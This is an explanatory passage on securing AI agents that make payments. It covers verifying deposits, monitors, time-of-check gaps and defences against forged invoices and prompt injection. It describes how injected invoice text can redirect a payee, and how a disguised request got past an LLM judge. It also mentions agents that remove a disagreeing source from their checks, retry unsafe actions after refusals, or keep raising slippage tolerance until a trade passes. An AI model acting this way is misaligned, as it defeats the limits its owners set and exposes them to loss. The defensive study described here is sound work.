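Suppose a company's agent must confirm a deposit with both the company's own node and an outside provider before it releases goods. If the provider doesn't answer, the agent can ask another outside operator. A second reply from the company's own nodes should not count as a second confirmation, so the agent should hold the goods if no outside operator answers.

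An outage at a required verifier can stop legitimate transactions, as a pause in trading can, but spare operators make such delays rarer. LayerZero's documentation lists LayerZero Labs as a required verifier in its typical default settings. If another company's verifier must also agree, a false statement from LayerZero Labs' verifier alone can't pass, but an outage there could still delay messages for many applications at once.

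The owner should also prevent the agent from changing the rule. LayerZero's report recommends that any change to an application's verifiers require several people's signatures, so that one stolen key can't weaken the setup. An agent that can edit its own list of sources could also weaken its checks by removing a source that disagrees with the others, perhaps because a tool reported that source as broken.

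### When a monitor sees something else

LayerZero's monitoring tools queried the compromised nodes and received correct answers. Its staff could therefore have seen the true state of Unichain while the verifier was reading a false one. A person who supervises a financial agent through a dashboard has the same problem if the dashboard makes its own requests instead of showing the responses the agent received.

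To catch this, a monitor has to examine the answer the agent actually received. The agent's software can save each answer, with its source, time and block number, before acting on it. A separate program can then query another operator about the same block and compare the two answers. Using the same block matters because two honest nodes may briefly disagree about the latest balance if one is a few seconds behind.

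LayerZero says it is developing a similar comparison between its verifier's view and those of other observers. OpenZeppelin reports that SEAL 911, a volunteer group that responds to cryptocurrency thefts, advises treating any mismatch between nodes as a possible attack. The comparison has to finish before an irreversible payment is made, because a later alarm would only help prevent the next one.

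### How much a quorum helps

A quorum accepts a claim only if a set number of sources agree. It does for yes-or-no facts roughly what a median does for prices. Suppose an agent asks three sources whether a payment has arrived and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. Each source is wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two sources are wrong or all three are:

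3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298.

That is about 0.03%, or one wrong answer in roughly 3,400.

Now suppose that a tenth of each source's errors have a cause that affects all three. This shared cause makes every source wrong 0.1% of the time, and each source is also wrong on its own about 0.9% of the time. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124,

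or about 0.12%. A small overlap has made the quorum four times less reliable, and the shared cause accounts for about four fifths of the wrong answers.

More sources barely help with the shared part:

| Sources that must agree | Wrong answer, independent errors | Wrong answer, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |
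| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

An owner with three sources would gain more from replacing one that shares a supplier with another than from adding two more that use the same supplier. Requiring all three to agree also causes more delays. If each source is independently wrong 1% of the time, at least one will be wrong in about 3% of cases, and the agent will have to stop and investigate.

The calculation suits a yes-or-no question, where two wrong sources always give the same answer. When the sources report an account balance, independent errors often produce different numbers, so the agent notices the disagreement. A shared cause is more likely to produce the same wrong number in every source.

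These figures describe accidents. They don't give the chance of a theft, because an attacker chooses which sources to corrupt and when. In a two-of-three quorum of LayerZero's two compromised nodes and one outside node, the compromised nodes would have outvoted the outside node even if it had stayed online and answered correctly. If each operator had one vote, however, LayerZero's nodes would have supplied only one of the two votes needed.

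Against an attacker, it is more useful to count how many separately run organisations would have to fail before the agent accepted a false claim. For KelpDAO's bridge, the number was one. Querying the same source again doesn't raise that number, just as retrying didn't help Tao and Yin's agents while a tool kept returning false results.

### Running a node

A company can depend less on providers by running its own node. A full node downloads the blocks and checks that each transaction follows the network's rules, so it rejects false records from other nodes of money an account never received. Many companies do this, although an Ethereum node needs regular updates and a drive of about two terabytes or more.

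SEAL 911 recommends local nodes for sensitive operations, but the two compromised nodes in the KelpDAO case were LayerZero's own. Running a node means trusting its software and everyone who can log in to the machine. It is safer to keep the node's administrator credentials away from the agent and to compare the node's responses with an outside provider's before large payments.

### Light clients and Merkle proofs

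A light client is a program that can check a node's answer without storing the whole blockchain. It downloads only the block headers, which are short summaries of the blocks, and asks a node to prove that a fact belongs to one of those blocks.

The proof relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same one. Suppose a block contains four transactions, A, B, C and D:

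1. The network hashes each transaction.
2. It combines the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, giving AB. It does the same with C and D, giving CD.
3. It combines and hashes AB and CD, giving a single hash called the root, and puts the root in the block header.

To prove that B is in the block, a node sends a Merkle proof, which consists of B, the hash of A and the hash CD. The light client hashes B, combines it with the hash of A to get AB, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the root in the header, B is in the block. Even in a tree of 1,048,576 transactions, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

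Bitcoin uses this kind of tree for transactions. Ethereum's tree has a different shape and also covers account balances, so a node can prove how much ETH an address held at a given block. The node can refuse to answer, but it can't report a false balance without making the proof fail.

The light client still has to verify that the header is genuine. In Bitcoin, it follows the chain of headers that took the most work to produce. In Ethereum, it relies on recent headers signed by a committee of 512 randomly chosen validators, and the committee changes about every 27 hours. Relying on the committee is less secure than running a full node, because members don't lose their deposits for signing a false header. An old proof also remains valid, so the agent has to check the header's date.

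Light clients such as Electrum, a long-established Bitcoin wallet, and Helios, a program for Ethereum, already check Merkle proofs. But many wallets and agent tools accept a provider's answer without checking it, so a developer has to choose this protection deliberately.

A Merkle proof would have made the KelpDAO forgery harder, because nodes can't prove that an invented transfer belongs to a genuine block. The verifier would still have needed a trustworthy block header from Unichain. It could have relied on the operator that orders Unichain's transactions for the header, or waited longer for Unichain to record its state on Ethereum.

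### Signed statements from a bank

A bank's books have no public headers, so an agent can't check a balance this way. The nearest equivalent is a statement with the bank's digital signature. Anyone with the bank's public key can confirm that the bank signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since, even if it arrived through a broker or another agent.

India uses signed bank data widely. Its account aggregator system lets people share their bank data with lenders and other companies through licensed intermediaries, and the central bank's rules require the customer's bank to sign it. In many other countries, customers get a PDF or a web page that others can't verify as easily.

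A statement with a valid signature can still be false. LayerZero's verifier signed a false statement with its real key, and a bank could do the same if its books contained a mistake. A genuine statement can also be out of date or concern a different account, so the agent should check the date and account number as well as the signature.

### Proofs of what a website returned

Most websites don't sign their pages. When a browser connects to a bank's site over HTTPS, it confirms that it has reached the real site, and the two agree on secret keys that protect the connection. But because the browser and the bank both hold these keys, a customer could forge a reply and claim that the bank had sent it. A saved copy of the session therefore can't prove to anyone else what the bank sent.

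Researchers have developed several ways around this. Town Crier, which Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, runs a program in a protected area of an Intel processor to fetch the page. The processor certifies which program is running, and the program signs the result. Users have to trust Intel's protection, which other researchers have since broken several times.

DECO, which Zhang and another group of colleagues presented in 2020, needs no special processor. The customer and a verifier each hold part of the secret key while the customer fetches the bank's page, so the customer can't forge the reply. The customer can then prove a single fact, such as a balance above $5,000, without revealing the exact amount. TLSNotary, an open-source project that began in 2013, splits the key in a similar way. It also lets the verifier, called a notary, sign the result for others to check, who must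 trust that the notary and the customer are not working together.

| Evidence | What the agent still trusts | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| Own full node | The node's software and the security of the machine | Yes, widely |
| Light client with Merkle proofs | The source of the headers | Yes, but many tools don't use one |
| Signed bank statement | The bank's books and its key | Yes, in some countries |
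| Town Crier | Intel's hardware and the website | Chainlink acquired it in 2018; it no longer appears to run as a separate service |
| DECO | The verifier and the website | Mainly in trials by Chainlink |
| TLSNotary | The notary and the website | Yes, on a small scale |

An agent rarely needs these web proofs to check its own account, because it can connect to the bank directly. They are more useful when the agent has no access to the account. For example, a lender's agent could ask an applicant for a proof of income instead of a screenshot. ZKP2P, a service through which people buy cryptocurrency from each other, has used such proofs to confirm payments made through the banking app Revolut.

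These web proofs show only what the website returned at a certain moment. If a fraudster's site falsely shows a payment as complete, the proof will still be valid, so the agent also has to check that the proof names the right website.

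## Keeping a check valid until the payment is made

An agent can read a balance, an address or a price correctly and still make the wrong payment, because any of these may change before the payment goes out. The time between reading a fact and acting on it is the check-to-use gap. Security researchers have long studied the same problem in programs that check a file and then open it, and call it time of check to time of use (TOCTOU).

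Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $500. The page shows $480 when the agent reads it. While the language model works out what to do, the price rises to $520, and the agent then clicks "Buy". The agent read the price correctly and its decision followed the instruction, but the purchase exceeds the user's limit.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for this kind of error in agents that use a web browser. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the agent reads it and *s*₂ the state when the agent acts. An action *a* is open to the error if

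*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂),

where Bind(*a*, *s*) is the button or value that the action refers to in state *s*. In other words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. Clicking "Buy" meant paying $480 in the first state and $520 in the second. An advert that loads in a corner of the page meets only the first half of the condition, so it does no harm.

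The condition is a little too broad for purchases. A price rise from $480 to $490 meets both parts of it, even though the user would still want the ticket. A payment guard therefore has to test whether the user's own condition still holds, as well as whether anything has changed.

### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured how long an agent operating a desktop computer took to respond to a screenshot with a mouse click. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, this delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds over ten tasks. The delay is much longer when the agent waits for a person's approval or makes several decisions from one reading.

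Most tasks with more than one step contain a gap between checking something and acting on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each of which needs at least two tool calls. They marked a task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable. A change between the calls could cause an error in these tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

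The researchers tried three defences on an agent built on GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request:** software reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the plan:** software looked for risky pairs of tools. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% in the agent's own plans. It knew only what each tool did, not what the user had asked for.
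- **Joining tools:** software combined risky pairs into a single tool that ran both steps without returning to the model in between. With all three defences in place, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a fall from about eight runs to five, which is too small to prove much. The shorter gap between check and action is more convincing, because joining the tools removes the model's processing time between them. But joining works only for steps that need no judgement in between. Ordinary code can make a payment if the balance is high enough, but it can't decide whether a supplier has met the terms of a contract.

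### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on DynWeb, a benchmark of nine purpose-built pages and five real websites that change while the agent is deciding. Some pages shift their layout, some change a price or the number of items in stock, and some use codes that expire. In one task, the agent may pay up to $600 for a ticket, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent reads it.

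All ten agents failed every task with a changed value or an expiring code. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, not by its position on the screen. That doesn't help with prices, since the agent can still click the correct button after the price has changed. Telling one agent to watch for page updates didn't improve its results.

They then added a check just before each of that agent's actions. Software recorded relevant changes to the page while the model was deciding, and if there were any, it cancelled the action and alerted the user. The agent failed each of the 14 tasks at least once in ten runs without the check, and failed none with it. The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. When the researchers tried to time page changes to fall within that gap, they succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials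 with one schedule and 3 of 1,000 with another.

The check cancels an action after any recorded change, even one that doesn't affect the purchase. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed adverts and similar updates will cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often. On a shopping site whose pages change frequently, the agent might rarely complete a payment.

Just before a click, Xu's defence for desktop agents takes a new screenshot and compares it with an earlier one, first around the click and then across the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. It stopped all 180 attacks that tried to redirect a click through visible changes to the screen, and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay. It raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

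The defence missed nearly all of another 45 attempts, in which the page behaved differently but looked the same. It could also miss a new price, because it ignores changes to less than 0.2% of the screen outside the area around the click. That is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 display, and two digits of ordinary text cover far fewer. Software that reads the price as a number and compares it with the user's limit would catch the change.

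### Why a second check cannot close the gap

Even if an agent checks the record a second time just before paying, the record can change between that check and the payment. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), using a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. When they forced each change to occur between the second check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were harmful, the same share as with no check at all.

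When changes came at random times instead, a second check let harmful actions through in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66.0% for unchecked actions in one of the busier settings. A second check therefore protects well against changes that happen by chance, but only weakly against someone who can choose when the change happens.

The gap between the check and the payment closes only when the system that executes the payment checks the condition and pays in a single step. Any other change then happens either before that step, so the check detects it, or after it, when the payment has already been made on valid terms. In Zheng and colleagues' forced tests, databases that worked this way made no harmful changes in 3,520 attempts, as long as the check covered the right conditions.

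For the ticket, the agent would have to send the shop an order such as "one ticket, for at most $500", and the shop's server would have to reject it if the price was $520. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature that would carry out a click only if a stated condition still held. This would catch changes on the page, but the page may be out of date, since the shop's server sets the price. If the shop doesn't accept a maximum price, the user could give the agent a single-use card number with a $500 limit, and the card issuer would decline a higher charge.

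An enforced condition may also cancel a deal that another system has already reported as done. Polymarket, where users bet on future events, matches orders on its own servers and then settles them on a blockchain. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.04 million matched trades that failed at settlement in the year to 15 August 2026, about 0.3% of all settlements. Trades often failed because an account no longer held enough money. The researchers attribute nearly half of the failures to traders who deliberately made their own trades fail.

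The settlement contract correctly refused these trades, but the other party had already received a report of a match. An agent that treats a match as final and makes a second trade to offset the first may end up holding only the second.

### Slippage limits

A slippage limit is a condition inside a trade that cancels it if the price is worse than a stated bound. On a blockchain exchange, the trader usually states the smallest amount to accept:

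minimum received = quoted amount × (1 − tolerance).

Take the pool from the earlier price example, which held 1,000 of token A and 1,000,000 of token B. It quotes about 90.9 A for 100,000 B. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent's minimum is 90.9 × 0.99 ≈ 90.0 A. Another buyer's trade may go through first and raise the price:

- If the other buyer spends 2,000 B, the agent's 100,000 B now buys 90.6 A, and the trade goes ahead.
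- If the other buyer spends 10,000 B, the agent's 100,000 B buys only 89.2 A. The contract cancels the trade, and the agent keeps its tokens but still pays the network fee.

No gap remains, because the contract compares the amounts in the same transaction that makes the trade.

The tolerance is hard to choose. According to *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (2025), a trade with a very low tolerance on Uniswap V2, an exchange of this kind, fails unless it runs before competing trades, while one with a very high tolerance always goes through. A tolerance of 50% would have let the agent above accept 45.5 A.

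The agent's software should calculate the minimum from the quote the agent based its decision on. If it takes 1% off a new quote just before trading, the limit moves with the price and the agent may buy at almost any price. A slippage limit also does not protect against a manipulated price, because it compares the trade with the quote and not with the token's value.

### Quotes that expire

Some sellers guarantee a price for a short time. A currency service might offer to sell €1,000 for $1,160 within the next 30 seconds. If the agent accepts in time, the service has to honour that price even if the market rate has changed. This works only if the seller's own system enforces the quoted price and the deadline, which a countdown on a web page doesn't prove.

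A quote has to last longer than the agent takes to decide. An agent that needs 13 seconds, as in the slowest of Xu's tasks, can't use a 10-second quote. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent that just retries an expired step may never finish. When a quote expires, the software should treat the new price as a new offer and check it against the user's limit, instead of accepting it automatically.

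A blockchain trade can have a deadline too. Without one, a transaction that the network delays for an hour may still execute within its slippage limit, even though the agent's reason for trading no longer applies.

### Updates that depend on a version number

A conditional update changes a record only if a stated condition still holds. Often the condition is that the record's version number, which the database raises with every change, is still the same as when the record was read. In the earlier example, an agent tried to send $400 after a subscription charge had cut its balance from $500 to $300. If the agent had read the balance at version 7, it could have told the bank to "pay $400 only if the version is still 7". The subscription charge would have raised the version to 8, so the bank would have refused the payment and the agent would have had to read the account again.

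A $5 deposit would also have raised the version and stopped the payment. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to refund up to £100 and proposes an £80 refund for a defective item. The proposal has to wait for approval. The table compares a version check with a check of only the facts that justify the refund.

| Change while the refund waits | Version check | Check of the relevant facts |
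|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Start again | Update the name and refund |
| The refund limit falls to £90 | Start again | Refund |
| The record now shows no defect | Start again | Reconsider |
| The refund limit falls to £50 | Start again | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Start again | Block |

In tests of 15 such changes, neither method let an invalid action through. The version check made the agent start again after every harmless change, while the check of relevant facts never did. Zheng and colleagues found that, in their database, the version check blocked 80% of harmless changes and the check of relevant facts blocked none.

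However, someone has to list the relevant facts and may forget one. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their list left out, and all five got past the check of relevant facts. The version check caught three. A developer who can't be sure the list is complete may therefore prefer the cruder version check for large payments.

The condition also has to cover every record the payment depends on. A company might keep its refund limits in one database and its orders in another. Lyu and colleagues tested this case by lowering the limit just after the final check. A system that tested only the order's version still issued the refund in all 100 runs. When it also tested the limit's version in the same step, it refused the refund in all 100. The runs repeated a single scenario, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often such failures occur.

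The software should record the version number rather than relying on the model to copy it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, small open models sometimes wrote a different number, and occasionally the record had reached that version by the time the agent acted. Harmful actions went through in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number, and in none when the software did.

A refusal should also explain what changed. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the agents tried the same unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals. When the message named the failed condition and its current value, they did so after 1.6%. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system with similar refusals for agents that edit shared files. An agent must state which version it read when it submits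 an edit, and if the edit is rejected, the agent receives the current file and a list of the changes. The system then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

### Limits that several payments share

Two payments can each pass a check and together break a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each want to send 1 credit, from different accounts. Both read the total as 9 and conclude that the payment is allowed, so the team spends 11. A version check on each account would not prevent this, because neither account changed unexpectedly.

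In a test with 256 attempted transfers and a budget for 50, about 80 went through when software checked a total it had read earlier. When the system ran the check and the transfer as a single step, exactly 50 went through.

A person's approval can become stale in the same way. Peng and Wu tested transfers that waited one second for approval while another transfer competed for the same budget. Checking the budget again after approval prevented overspending, but every approved transfer failed because the competing transfer had already used the money. Reserving the money when the request went to the approver kept every approval valid, and the competing transfer was refused instead. Card authorisations similarly set money aside before the merchant collects it. A reservation needs its own expiry, or a forgotten request could tie up the budget indefinitely.

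### Turning silent failures into refusals

When a condition fails, the agent finds out that nothing happened. A silent failure is worse, because the action goes wrong but is reported as successful. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies how to turn silent failures into refusals. Althoubi ran tests on typed computer commands and edits to program files, not payments, and assumed that nobody was attacking the agent.

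The results depended heavily on how the agent identified the text to change. If an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line above them before the edit, the editing software replaces the wrong lines and reports success. This happened in 99.1% of cases after a one-line shift. When the agent instead quoted the text to replace and the software required an exact match, the edit was either made in the right place or failed with an error.

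The instruction "Pay the third invoice" may refer to a different invoice after a new one arrives. "Pay invoice 1047 from Hill Supplies, $400" is safer because it fails without paying anyone if no unpaid invoice matches those details.

Exact matching rejects many edits that would have been fine, so Althoubi also built a guard that accepts a close match if it is clearly better than any other. The guard made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on files that had changed, it made only 51% of the single edits. A looser method made 98% but put about 2% in the wrong place. A separate check caught 95.8% of invalid commands and flagged 7% to 10% of valid ones, depending on its settings.

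The looser method may be better for program files, since later tests can catch a bad edit and the programmer can undo it. When a payment is irreversible, the payer can reasonably accept many more refusals from the stricter method, as long as someone deals with them before the bills are overdue.

### How often conditions cancel trades

In *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) counted 1.51 billion failed transactions on the Solana blockchain between August 2023 and July 2024, slightly more than the number that succeeded. Unmet price or profit conditions, which include slippage limits, and errors the researchers call "invalid status" together accounted for 67.18% of the failures. Transactions from automated accounts failed 58.43% of the time.

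Most of these failures were probably speculative orders from trading bots, which often set a condition that cancels the order if the expected profit has gone. *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that most failed transactions on several networks built on Ethereum were token swaps, many of them apparently from bots that exploit price differences between exchanges. An agent that buys a token once a week should fail far less often, though each failure may still cost a fee.

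If the agent responds to a cancelled trade by raising its tolerance from 1% to 2% and then to 5% until the trade goes through, the original limit gives no protection. The owner should therefore cap the tolerance and the number of retries in software that the agent can't change.

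## Deciding whether to pay, wait or ask a person

An agent's checks can give mixed answers. Suppose an agent wants to pay a $4,000 invoice. The balance is high enough and the amount matches the purchase order, but the supplier's account number is new and a second source for the exchange rate hasn't replied. The agent's software has to turn these four answers into one action:

| Result of the checks | Action |
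|---|---|
| Every required check passed and the amount is within the limits | Pay |
| An answer is missing, or a deposit is still pending | Wait and check again, until a deadline |
| Evidence conflicts, or the payee's details are new | Ask a person |
| The payment breaks a fixed limit | Refuse |

The software should take the most cautious action that any result requires, so this invoice goes to a person. It should not average the results, because a sufficient balance is not evidence of who owns the new account.

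### Keeping the final rule in ordinary code

Many published designs put this final rule in ordinary code, outside the language model. Barton and colleagues' trading system did so, and Eftsure recommends it for payee checks. Given the same balance and limit, code gives the same answer every time, while a language model may not. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists as an open question how AI systems with variable outputs can meet the predictable requirements of payment law.

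Code is also harder to manipulate than a model. The model has already read the email or web page that may be false when it decides, whereas code that compares an account number with a stored entry doesn't take the explanation for the change as input. But the code has to get the result of a payee check from the bank, the supplier file or the person who made the callback, not from the agent.

*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to payment details. In HMASP, the system it describes, language models interpret a request and pass it to one of three tasks: registering a card, listing saved cards or paying. When a task needs a card number, the software pauses, asks the user for it, checks its format and stores it in a variable. Later steps read the variable, so no model has to rewrite the number and risk changing it.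 But the format check doesn't establish whose card it is, and if the stored number is wrong, later steps will still use it.

The models still choose which task to start, and the weaker ones often failed at that. GPT-4.1 completed all 250 payment requests, Qwen2.5-32B completed 95.6% and Llama 3.1-8B only 4.0%. The payments were simulated, and the researchers left payment-specific safeguards to future work.

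### Adding up risk over several steps

A rule that examines one action at a time can miss a fraud in which every step looks nearly normal. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, combine fixed rules with a second language model that acts as a judge. Their system, FinHarness, works as follows:

1. Rules score each user message for the type of request, the amount, urgency and signs of manipulation, such as an approval code that doesn't exist. Mild warnings fade as the conversation goes on, but the most serious ones last for the whole session.
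2. Before each tool call, other rules score the call. They consider how much the tool can change, whether the values are unusual and whether the agent has skipped a verification step.
3. The higher of the two scores becomes the risk score for that step.
4. The software adds up the last five scores. If the total exceeds 1.0, GPT-4o judges the step. Otherwise the cheaper GPT-4o mini does.
5. The software carries out a step that the judge calls safe and blocks one that it calls unsafe. If the judge is uncertain, the agent receives the evidence and may continue, change its plan, refuse or ask a person.

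In one example, an attacker asks the agent to approve a 20-million-yuan invoice for vague consulting services. Each step scores only 0.22. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, which triggers a review by the stronger judge. The agent then refers the case to a person.

The FinHarness paper reports tests on FinVault, a benchmark with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases from lending, insurance and similar work. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini.

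| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o judging every step, without FinHarness | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, with GPT-4o judging every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| InferAct, adapted for this test | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16 and legitimate approvals by two. Without it, the agent already failed to approve more than half of the legitimate cases, so the small loss is weak evidence of how FinHarness would affect a competent agent. Its advantage over GPT-4o judging alone was too small to rule out chance. InferAct stopped all but one attack, but it also prevented nearly all the useful work.

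FinHarness made 138 calls to GPT-4o, compared with 646 when GPT-4o judged every step. These counts only partly measure the resources used, because the researchers didn't record the length of the calls or the computing time for the rest of the system.

An attacker's explanation may mislead a model that reads it when judging a request. In a separate set of attacks, 25.0% of 24 direct instructions succeeded against FinHarness, compared with 8.3% against GPT-4o mini judging alone. One message presented a change to an audit record as a routine correction, and GPT-4o accepted this. Jia and colleagues suggest rejecting such requests with a simple rule before any model judges them.

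### Tracing who supplied each detail

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, look at where each part of a proposed action came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line telling the agent to pay account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but it has no authority to change the recipient. PROVISO makes its decision after the agent proposes an action and before anything happens:

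1. Software labels the user's request and the owner's policy as trusted, and labels tool results, documents and web pages as external.
2. It adds the proposed action and an alternative, which is either a refusal or another way to do the task.
3. A small neural network compares all of this material in two rounds. The first round might find that the recipient differs from the user's choice, and the second might find where the other recipient came from.
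4. The network estimates how likely each action is to be safe and useful. The software carries out the better one, using a threshold that the developers set on development data, which they kept separate from the test data.

The network makes the decision outside the agent's language model. It learns from labelled examples and has no written rule about recipients, so the agent's owner can't inspect the decision as easily as ordinary code.

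| Benchmark | Harmful cases that got through | Legitimate cases blocked or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSafe (unsafe tool calls) | 1 of 340 | 5 of 367 |
| SkillsBench (malicious add-ons for agents) | 26 of 150 | 15 of 1,500 |
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 7 of 2,516 | 12 of 97 |

On a fourth benchmark, ANCHOR, which tests responses to harmful user requests, PROVISO caused no harm and completed all 80 legitimate tasks. The researchers also built a test with simulated bank payments, in which the documents contradicted the user's authorisation a quarter of the time. PROVISO got the recipient, amount, subject and date all correct in 88.5% of cases and made unsafe transfers in fewer than 0.4%.

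The network needs little computing power to run and trains in minutes once the text has been prepared, but each new setting needs its own labelled examples. Choosing between two ways of doing a task also requires trying both in a copy of the environment. Few banks could offer such a copy for real payments, so a payment system would mostly use PROVISO to choose between paying and refusing. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to defeat it.

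A detail can be false even when its source is known. If a forged invoice inflates the amount but names the right supplier, the payment satisfies PROVISO's principle, because the user authorised the recipient and the invoice was allowed to supply the amount. The agent has to compare the invoice with the purchase order to catch the error.

### What a signed authorisation proves

Sellers and banks also need to know that a user allowed an agent to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) documents this permission in signed records called mandates. A user might approve "one shirt, under $30", and the signature lets other companies confirm that nobody has changed those terms. According to *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), AP2's records can show the user's approved limits and what information each participant received.

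The card networks have their own schemes. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce the limits in that instruction and keep records. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent to the company it deals with. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes a live pilot in which the billing company Billtrust uses the protocol to authenticate agents before they pay invoices through another company, BILL.

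Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme creates a record that the consumer, seller, bank and card network can all consult in a dispute, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*. It is meant to work alongside protocols such as AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* adds that each party sees only the transaction details it needs.

Some of these systems use the signed terms to make the decision. J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, tested an agent from Hyundai Card that requested currency trades to keep a euro account funded. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and compared each request with a signed mandate. Kinexys could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or deny it.

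A signed authorisation can show who allowed a purchase and on what terms, but not that the agent's beliefs about the world are true. Suppose a user signs permission to pay Hill Supplies up to $500, and a forged $400 invoice then gives the agent a thief's account number. The agent is genuine, the signature is valid and the payment is within the limit. The payment would fail only if the signed terms also included the supplier's account number, which somebody would have had to confirm beforehand.

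Luitel's criticism, published in August 2026, concerns disputes. If a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway, the seller has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that appears in all the records, and having the seller check the signed limits before accepting an order. AP2 provides part of this, but doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

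The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects different companies' systems.

Written terms also can't cover everything a user cares about. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every stated condition, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition.

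On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that shopping agents could increase scams and fraud. They said the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections (The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, 2026). They were also concerned about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

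PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that banks want each purchase to carry a record of what the customer asked for and authorized, and what happened before and after payment. If that record also included what the agent had read, it could help investigators find a false balance or a forged invoice, though usually after the money was gone.

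Some companies have begun to offer compensation. In April 2026, American Express became the first card network to offer purchase protection for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

### Spending limits and delays

A spending limit works even if everything the agent believes is false. With limits of $500 per payment and $2,000 per day, a completely misled agent can lose at most $2,000 in a day. The daily limit matters because the agent could otherwise make any number of $500 payments. Goodwin also recommends limits on the type of transaction, the seller and the timing, and says a user's decision to withdraw permission should take effect before the next transaction.

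Delays give people time to discover a mistake. UK banks must normally complete a domestic transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. They may delay the payment only if they need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, and they must normally tell the customer of the delay and the reasons.

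A bank's hold on a payment helps most if the bank's question about it reaches a person. An agent that answers the bank itself may repeat the explanation from a forged invoice. It might also mistake the delay for a failure and pay again from another account, so its software should treat a held payment as pending.

Banks may hold many legitimate agent payments too. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that fraud systems may flag a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server as suspicious, though this is routine for an agent.

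### Whether human approval makes a payment safe

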